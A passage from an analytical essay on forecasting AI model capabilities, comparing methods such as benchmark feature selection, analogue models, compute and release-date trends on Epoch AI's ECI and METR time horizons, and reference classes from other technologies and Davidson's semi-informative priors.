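The same approach works within a single benchmark, where each question can serve as a feature. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predict a model's full score from its answers to a small share of the questions. They choose questions by relevance, which is how much a question's result reveals about the full score, and redundancy, which is how much it reveals about the results on questions already chosen. Both criteria also matter for analogues.

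Their method starts with the most relevant question and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

relevance / average redundancy.

Suppose question A has a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.20, and question B has 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing relevance by redundancy gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 3, so the method picks B even though A would be the better predictor by itself. This method worked better than choosing by relevance alone.

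Bowyer and colleagues used results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions to predict full scores more accurately than existing methods did. Their method performed poorly when there were very few earlier models. Including joint effects between pairs of questions improved the forecasts, but including joint effects among larger groups did not improve them further. The number of past cases limited how well the researchers could choose features and how complex a relation they could fit.

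Another kind of likeness comes from the text that models produce. In *PhyloLM* (2024), Nicolas Yax, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Stefano Palminteri borrowed a formula that geneticists use to compare populations. They gave models the beginnings of texts, recorded the first few characters of many continuations, and calculated

S = Σ p(x)q(x) / √(Σ p(x)² × Σ q(x)²).

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of two models' continuations that begin with x, and the sums run over all beginnings and all prompts. S is 1 if the models have identical shares and 0 if they never produce the same continuation. The distance between the two models is −log S.

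Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The distances largely reproduced the known model families and also helped predict benchmark scores. The method is useful when a developer reveals nothing about how a model was trained, but it requires access to the model. It could also overestimate the scores of a small model trained to imitate a larger one's answers, since the two may write similarly but differ in ability.

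### Can a forecaster predict a score on a new benchmark?

When a benchmark is new, no earlier model has a score on it, so the forecaster must look for similar tests. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, they wrote a description of the task and the testing procedure, leaving out the benchmark's name and the scores. They asked other language models to predict the result from this description.

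They also tried a direct analogue forecast. A program turned each description into a list of numbers, found the tests with the most similar lists, and based its prediction on their scores. The table shows the average errors in points.

| Method | Results from 2023–2024 | Results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

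Using similar tests reduced the error by only 7 to 8%. Two test descriptions can resemble each other because they share a subject, while difficulty depends on something else, such as how many steps an answer requires. GPT-5 reduced the error by about a third and did equally well on results published after its training data ended, so memorized scores probably don't fully explain the improvement. Seven doctoral students who tried 140 of the predictions had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 points when the average score was used as the prediction on the same set.

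GPT-5's training data probably included a great deal about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, an advantage that forecasters of a new model lack. Its remaining error of nearly 15 points is also about as large as the compute-only forecast's error on known benchmarks. Park and colleagues found GPT-5 more reliable at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder, especially when the scores differed a lot.

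### What happened to forecasts made in advance?

Forecasts published before the result are stronger evidence than tests on past scores. OpenAI described the best-known example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted its performance on the programming test HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted the relation

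average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants. If a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the left side from 1.6 to 0.4, for example, the typical pass rate rises from about 20% to about 67%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast for one group was very accurate, and the forecasts for the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest problems. One feature was enough to predict the scores because OpenAI had built the smaller models for this purpose and could keep the training method largely the same. Outside forecasters have to use the models that developers release, which differ in many ways.

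In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on past scores of 38 models, then chose a simple one for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. The method predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then uses that rating to predict the model's benchmark score. It needs no information about compute, which the leading developers rarely publish.

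"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that at the start of 2026, an agent with a simple harness would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best agent with a carefully tuned harness would score 87%. By then, the benchmark's public leaderboard showed about 74% for Claude Opus 4.5 with a very simple harness, and Anthropic had reported 80.9% for the same model.

The forecast for the best agent was about 6 points too high, and the one for a simple harness was about 20 points too low. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed from those in the original data. But Pimpale and colleagues expected careful tuning to add 33 points, and the actual gap was about 7. Models had improved so much that they needed less help from the harness on this test, so its effect in past data was no longer a good guide. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts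 might be too low because they didn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

### Why do forecasts from earlier models fail?

Some forecasts fail because of how a benchmark turns gradual progress into a score. Suppose each task has ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 0.7^10, or about 3%, of the tasks. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A forecaster who has seen only models near 3% could easily mistake the later gains for a sudden new ability.

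Measuring progress on single steps would make the trend easier to see. Taking logarithms also helps, since the logarithm of the final score on a ten-step task is ten times the logarithm of the success rate per step. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 used logarithms in this way. But the method requires smaller models that succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore works worst on the hardest problems, where progress may matter most.

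Other failures occur because lower loss doesn't always bring a higher score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data on how benchmark scores change as loss falls and found a predictable relation in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the pattern completely. So a good fit among earlier models is weak evidence that the same curve will hold under slightly different conditions.

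The most serious failures come from relevant features that are missing from the data, such as the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness in September 2026. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. A forecaster who used one of these scores as the analogue for a model tested in the other harness could make an error several times larger than those in most of the comparisons above.

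### How far do these results apply to frontier models?

The most accurate method from Cai and colleagues is hard to use for frontier models because developers often keep training compute secret. Outside estimates can be off by a factor of three or more. In the earlier example, where ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, a threefold overestimate would raise a 60% forecast to 69%. An error in the compute estimate could therefore add more error to the forecast than the 4.8 points that separated forecasts from results among open models.

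The open models are also smaller and older. Cai and colleagues calculated the best use of compute only up to 180 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, to stay within the range of their data. Their scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped accepting models in March 2025. Kearns reports that the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete, partly because its tests didn't measure models' abilities as agents. Neither model size nor the number of training tokens captures the more recent gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

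Matching the family probably remains useful, because a feature that stands in for many unknown ones is even more valuable when model details are secret. Matching the harness is just as important for tests of agents. Figures for size and data seem less worth seeking, even where they exist, because they did not improve predictions once the family was known. Additional skills are useful mainly for forecasting a single benchmark, or after the new model has some scores of its own.

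A forecaster could start from the predecessor's score in the same harness and adjust it for the increase in compute or, if that is unknown, for the time between the releases. Among open models, the corresponding method usually predicted a larger model from a smaller one of the same generation. A new frontier model more often belongs to the next generation, so the forecast also depends on whether the family still performs as well for a given amount of compute when the developer changes the training recipe.

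## Do model generations form a stable pattern?

A forecaster who starts from a predecessor's score still has to estimate how far the successor's score will be from it. The forecaster could assume that scores rise by the same number of points with every generation, every year, or every tenfold increase in training compute. At most one of these rules can be exactly right, because developers release main versions at irregular intervals and increase compute by different factors. A rule describes a stable pattern if it also predicts gains between generations that were not used to derive it.

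The ECI is the most convenient scale for testing whether model generations form a stable pattern, since it covers the main model families from early 2023 on. But a pattern can be stable on one scale and not on another. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a constant gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, so the same progress is linear on the ECI and exponential in hours.

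### Generations or years?

The table below lists main version changes at four developers. The scores behind it come from the edition Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later and scored 167. The gains and rates are calculated directly from those scores.

| Step | Gain in ECI points | Months between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 29 | 9.9 |
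| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 13 | 15.8 |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 7.0 | 8 | 11.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 16.5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 18.6 | 14 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.7 | 14 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 17.4 | 9 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA 65B to Llama 2 70B | 3.9 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 10.5 | 12 | 10.8 |

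The largest gain between generations is six times the smallest, while the fastest yearly rate of gain is a little over twice the slowest. Generations that took longer to arrive usually gained more, and the length of the wait alone accounts for about two thirds of the variation in gains. Months are therefore a better unit for forecasting than generations.

The yearly rate varies too. It rose at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stayed near 11 points at Meta. Some of the early figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus overlap, so the gain from one to the other could have been between zero and about 15 points.

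A yearly rate also has the practical drawback of predicting the score for a date rather than for a version. Someone who wants to forecast GPT-7's score must first guess when OpenAI will release it. At 14 points a year, a six-month error in that guess adds 7 points of error to the forecast.

### Version numbers are a poor unit

Developers follow no fixed rule when they choose version numbers. Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, a smaller gain than those from two earlier minor version updates. Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher than Opus 4.5, which scored 5.5 points higher than Opus 4.1.

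OpenAI's numbering is even harder to use. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the company released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, under a separate series of names. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points more than GPT-4, 12.4 more than GPT-4.5, and only 2.5 more than o3-pro, OpenAI's best model two months earlier. All three are fair measures of GPT-5's gain. They differ because most of the gain had already come with the reasoning models before GPT-5's release.

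Models with the same version number can also score very differently. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released 12 days later, scored 143.6. The gap is about as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

Even a model's full name may cover versions with different capabilities. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed that measured capability can change considerably with a later checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint could not complete. Someone who used the earlier result as the analogue would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint.

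The size of a step also depends on the index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that, at launch, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead on that month's version of the index. A forecaster who predicted "no gain" and one who predicted "a solid gain" could both have claimed to be right within a few days.

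### Equal gains for equal compute?

Compute looks like a more natural unit than a version number, and it works fairly well within one generation, but the score gained from a given increase in compute changes between generations. In Epoch AI's table, the largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 15 points more, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has fifty times as many as its smallest and scores 14 points more. This agrees with the falling return to compute that Ho and colleagues measured in the same two generations.

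Scores also rise without larger models. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models went from 122.6 to 127.4 between April and December 2024, over versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher.

GPT-5 is the clearest failure of the compute rule. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. Yet GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher. A gain of that size would have needed roughly 30 times the compute at the average return Ho and colleagues found for LLaMA models. A forecaster who knew only the exact compute of both models would have expected GPT-5 to be slightly worse than GPT-4.5.

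Nobody outside the companies can test the rule properly on recent models. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models than for open ones, especially among recent models. The rule may still hold for developers who keep a training recipe fixed, as OpenAI largely did when it predicted GPT-4's test scores from smaller models. However, developers usually change the recipe when they release a new main version.

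### Forecasting GPT-6 from GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150.0. Suppose a forecaster then wanted to predict the score of GPT-6 Astra and knew it would arrive 13 months later. The four forecasts below are reconstructions from Epoch AI's scores, not Epoch AI's own predictions.

| Rule | Calculation | Forecast | Error (actual score 167) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 17 too low |
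| Continue the yearly rate since GPT-4 | 150 + 9.9 × 1.07 | 161 | 6 too low |
| Continue the yearly rate since April 2024 | 150 + 16.9 × 1.07 | 168 | 1 too high |
| Repeat the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 150 + 23.8 | 174 | 7 too high |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gave a worse forecast than the trend since April 2024, even though it matched on developer, model family and change in version number. This is because it differed on the feature that mattered most, the length of the wait. Shrinking the step in proportion to the shorter wait gives the 161 in the second row, which is too low because progress had sped up in the meantime.

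The third row depends on hindsight. Its rate is measured from GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.6 in April 2024, to GPT-5, but a forecaster could just as reasonably have started at another record-setting model. Starting at o1-mini in September 2024 gives 166, o1 in December 2024 gives 162, and o3 in April 2025 gives 160. Epoch AI later dated an acceleration to April 2024, but it used data through December 2025, four months after GPT-5. In August 2025, a forecaster should have given a range at least as wide as 160 to 168, because the scores did not show which end was better.

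OpenAI's record since GPT-4 also contains only two steps between main versions, which is too few to test a trend with two adjustable numbers. Any such trend can pass through both exactly. For example,

gain = 11.5 + 0.43 × months

reproduces the 23.8 points in 29 months and the 17 points in 13 months. It also implies that a new main version released the day after the last one would gain 11.5 points, which is absurd. An extra step should expose the mistake. In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5 a score of 118.6 and GPT-4, a year later, 125.8. That is a gain of about 7 points where the formula predicts 17. But the uncertainty interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, so even this third step can't rule the formula out.

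### When the trend broke

Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best score sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its later analysis divided the models by type instead of date. The scores of record-setting models rose 14 points a year for those that reason at length before answering and 6 points a year for those that don't.

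Extrapolating the older trend would have given a badly wrong forecast. The line for models without reasoning, extended from February 2025 to September 2026, reaches only 145, which is 22 points below GPT-6 Astra's score. Using GPT-5's score as the forecast would have been more accurate.

The break is harder to date than to detect. The first reasoning models in the index came out in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's date for the acceleration, and METR's time horizons seem to have sped up in October. Part of the discrepancy comes from the assumed shape of the curve. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If analysts allow a change of slope but no jump, the bend has to come early to make up that distance. The two lines meet in February 2024 if extended backward, before OpenAI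 had released any reasoning model. Ho and colleagues add that their test for acceleration assumes a single break, while a real acceleration may be gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. To imitate real forecasting, the analysts fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

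Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning models had an initial jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may explain the difference. However, WeirdML covers only about a year before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a break with confidence. If the training does explain the difference, a new kind of training can break the pattern for some capabilities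 but not others, and the general index would be a poor guide to when progress on a narrow skill will speed up.

### METR's doubling times

The doubling time of METR's time horizons depends heavily on the starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates with a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are near four months. Newsroom America reports four months for METR's chart as it stood before the November 2026 update.

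| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where a 5-hour horizon would be after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours |

A short window reflects a real change sooner but rests on fewer models. METR's original paper mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on six data points. It turned out to be roughly right, but a cautious forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to keep the seven-month doubling time.

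All four forecasts in the table lie beyond the range METR could measure reliably for most of 2026. Globaia gives METR's longest horizon as about 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. Because METR has too few tasks of that length, the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues past them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the true rate had doubled or halved in the spring of 2026, METR's chart would hardly have shown it.

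METR's November update added much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

The trend may also fail to carry over to everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that the models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and METR's human timings and OpenAI's internal records don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that real research work follows the benchmark trend.

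### A trend that broke twice in six months

AISI's estimates for cyberattacks changed even faster. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, and the second by a factor of 5.9.

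Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster trend. They came from different developers, so a peculiarity of one model family can't easily explain the jump. But there are only two of them, and in a narrow set of tasks a single new skill, such as chaining several steps of an attack, could raise a score once without changing the rate of improvement afterwards.

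Either trend would have underestimated GPT-5.5, but a forecast based on Mythos Preview would not have. Just after a break in the trend, a rival's recent model can predict a developer's next model better than a long record of that developer's own earlier models.

### One steady pace or a series of different causes?

The best evidence for stability is the ECI since September 2024. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between then and June 2026, and all of them lie within 2.2 points, or about two months of progress, of Epoch AI's straight line. The line also passed a small test when GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on 3 September 2026. Fitted to data from 1 September, the line gave 165.3 for that day, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. From GPT-5 to Astra the rate was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI found for the whole period.

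Part of this regularity comes from counting only records. A model that falls short of the previous best is left out of the fit, so the points can't scatter downward. The best result across several developers also improves more smoothly than any one developer's results, because when one makes little progress, another usually sets the next record. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about 12 points below the line when it came out in April 2025. The line is therefore a good baseline for the best model on a given date, but a much weaker one for a particular company's next model.

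The pattern may not be stable, because progress in each period seems to have had its own cause. Until 2024, developers mostly trained larger models on more data. From late 2024, they added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. If one cause fades before another replaces it, progress will slow, even if the trend has been steady so far.

*METR Time Horizons* makes this argument about reinforcement learning and predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. When such training takes 1% of a developer's compute, a tenfold increase raises total compute by only 9%. When it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress that relied on scaling up this training should therefore slow once it takes a large share of compute. The reasoning is sound, but through November 2026 the slowdown hadn't appeared in the ECI or in METR's chart.

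A newer cause may have replaced it. METR investigated Anthropic and attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to the use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the overall speed-up was a factor of about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. It called the 80% figure very uncertain and noted that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

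Epoch AI's independent scores support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). But Sonnet 4.5 was 5 points below the industry line, and Fable 5 was half a point above it. Much of the faster growth was therefore Anthropic catching up, which one developer can do even if the frontier advances at the same pace as before.

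Scores from November 2026 make a bend in the trend more likely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record of 174, above what the pre-Astra trend would have predicted. That trend gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval reaching up to 174. Zvi, in *AI #195*, adds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the record. It gained 7 points over GPT-6 Astra in less than three months, though only the second digit of the version number changed. GPT-5.1 showed no gain over GPT-5 in about the same time.

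The scores aren't quite comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of computing the index, which may have changed the scores slightly, but that change alone probably doesn't explain a 6-point gap.

Two high scores aren't enough to tell whether the frontier jumped once or began to climb faster. The record in November 2027 should be about 188 if it jumped once and the old rate of 14 points a year resumes, or about 202 if the rate has doubled. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* finds the same ambiguity in Anthropic's data. The scores of the company's public models are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, and only the scores of its unreleased models rule that out. Outside forecasters don't have those scores until the models are released, which is too late to use them in forecasting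 those models.

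## How well do analogies with other technologies and past events forecast?

When a trend in AI capabilities changes, as it may have done in late 2026, older AI models become less useful for forecasting. Forecasters then often turn to cases outside AI, such as electricity, nuclear weapons or the Industrial Revolution. These cases have no benchmark scores to compare, so forecasters have to judge how similar they are to AI. Researchers have tested how well people judge this kind of similarity, mostly in politics and business.

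### Can people judge which past cases are similar?

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water, by choosing from a short list. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, while picking at random would have been right about 28% of the time. An earlier paper by the pair, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts hardly better. More confident forecasts weren't more accurate either. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the 35 low-confidence ones, though chance could explain a gap of that size.

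Using structured analogies raised experts' accuracy to 46%. Each expert lists past conflicts that resemble the new one, rates how similar they are, and notes which of the possible decisions matches each outcome. An administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case rated most similar, so the expert can't adjust it to fit a hunch. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were right.

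That last figure doesn't show that a second analogy or direct experience improves forecasts, because neither was assigned at random, and people who have them probably know more about such conflicts in general.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tried a simpler version on two government schemes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 toward a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Twenty unaided experts forecast five results of the schemes. Another twenty listed similar cases, then made their own forecasts without a fixed rule.

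The analogies reduced the average error by 8.4% but didn't help on every question. For the share of students who would buy a laptop, the error was 11.9 percentage points with analogies and 10.1 without. For the number of weeks until half the students had joined, the analogies cut the error from 7.5 to 5.1 weeks, which was still larger than the true answer of 3.5 weeks.

Most of these experts recalled only one or two cases, and some recalled none. Those who thought of two or three seemed to do better, and so did those who rated their cases as very similar. A separate group of experts pooled their cases in a discussion, and their error was 54% smaller than that of unaided judgement. However, Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help, and one group of five, all highly experienced, is too little evidence to overturn that finding.

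In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* that a larger reference class of similar investments worked better than a few cases the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise, in which a team expected a median return of about 50% and then saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. This suggests that the team was too optimistic, though only the investment's eventual return could confirm it.

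The second test by Lovallo and colleagues concerned films. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that ordinary moviegoers read short summaries of 19 new films and rated how similar each was to earlier ones. If s is the average similarity rating of an earlier film and y its revenue, the forecast for a new film is

(s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …).

For example, if three earlier films earned $200 million, $50 million and $20 million and have similarity ratings of 2, 5 and 8, the forecast is $54 million. A plain average would give $90 million, and using only the most similar film's earnings would give $20 million. The moviegoers' forecasts were on average twice as accurate as forecasts from expert opinion and standard regression, and particularly good at identifying films that would earn little.

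These studies don't show whether the number of analogues or their closeness matters more, because none varied the two separately. The film and investment results favor using many cases, and the film results also favor giving closer cases more weight. But studios can choose from thousands of earlier films, all made for the same market, while forecasters of advanced AI have only a handful of loosely similar technologies.

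### How often do technologies jump ahead of their trends?

The research group AI Impacts looked at how often technologies of all kinds improve suddenly, instead of choosing the technology most like AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

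AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a trend stood at 600 units and was rising by 2 units a year, an invention that reached 800 units five years later would deliver 100 years of progress in 5, putting it 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts called such a jump a discontinuity, and classed it as moderate if it was 10 to 100 years ahead and large if it was more than 100. It called a discontinuity robust if the new point clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

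Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Ten events produced all of these discontinuities, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. On average, each trend had about one such discontinuity per thousand years.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers had no formal procedure for selecting cases and deliberately looked for jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere counted 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumed that a closer investigation would find a third of them large and robust. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which he thought might still be too high.

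Extending a trend in AI can be unsafe even when discontinuities are rare. At 14 ECI points a year, a discontinuity equal to ten years of progress would be 140 points, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The first reasoning models had a nine-month lead, far too small to count as a discontinuity, yet forecasts that continued the older trend soon went badly wrong. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump in chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won a major contest in 2012.

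A change in the rate of progress can matter more than a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, finds this in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. After researchers discovered a new family of them in the 1980s, the highest working temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4.

Whether a past technology shows a jump also depends on which outcome is measured. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as an equal weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as an equal weight of TNT, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried short messages far faster than a ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about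 1,400 words.

For AI forecasters, Grace's explanations of particular jumps may be more useful than the average rate. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Someone who followed both speed and range could have seen the jump coming. If AI agents keep improving at single steps but can't yet finish a whole project reliably, the value of the projects they complete could jump in a similar way once they can.

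### From reference classes to a yearly chance of advanced AI

*Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021) used reference classes to estimate when AI might do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Davidson called the estimate semi-informative because it uses only the start of AI research in 1956, the lack of success since then, and the success rates of comparable efforts. It ignores how close current systems seem to be to this goal.

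Davidson treated each year of research as an attempt with an unknown chance of success. If f is the chance in the first year and n the number of years that have passed without success, then

chance in the next year = 1 / (1/f + n).

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such problems, sets f, the chance of success in the first year, at 1/2. With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, it gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But it also implies that researchers had an even chance of succeeding in 1956, which Davidson considered far too high.

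He therefore chose f by looking at reference classes, such as ambitious goals of serious research fields, technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. He preferred a value of 1/300, in a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. For the conjectures, he used an AI Impacts estimate that about 1 in 170 open conjectures is resolved each year. The table shows the results of his formula for these values.

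| First-year chance (f) | Basis | Chance in 2021 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | Low end of Davidson's range | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | Davidson's preferred value | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 1/234 | 6.4% |
| 1/100 | High end of Davidson's range | 1/164 | 8.9% |

The result varies sixfold across Davidson's range, and 64 years of data do little to narrow that spread. The result also depends on how attempts are counted, because AI research has grown so much that a year in the 2020s contains far more attempts than a year in the 1960s. When Davidson also considered versions that counted researchers or computing power, his overall estimate for 2036 rose to about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

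If a forecaster uses this method alone, the estimated yearly chance of success falls over time, even as AI improves. With f at 1/300, it falls from 1/364 in 2021 to 1/370 in 2027, because six more years have passed without success. The calculation doesn't include GPT-4 or its successors. Davidson intended the estimate only as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using evidence about AI itself. Once that evidence is strong, the choice of reference class matters much less.

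### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Forecasters can predict a case from the record of similar cases, which is called an outside view, or from the details of the case itself, which is called an inside view. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated which approach is better suited to forecasting advanced AI.

Hanson's reference class was the few times economic growth sped up. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the start of farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The first speedup was 250-fold and the second 60-fold. If machine intelligence brought a third speedup of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also expected the gains to spread across the economy, because no single group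 had kept the benefits of farming or industry to itself.

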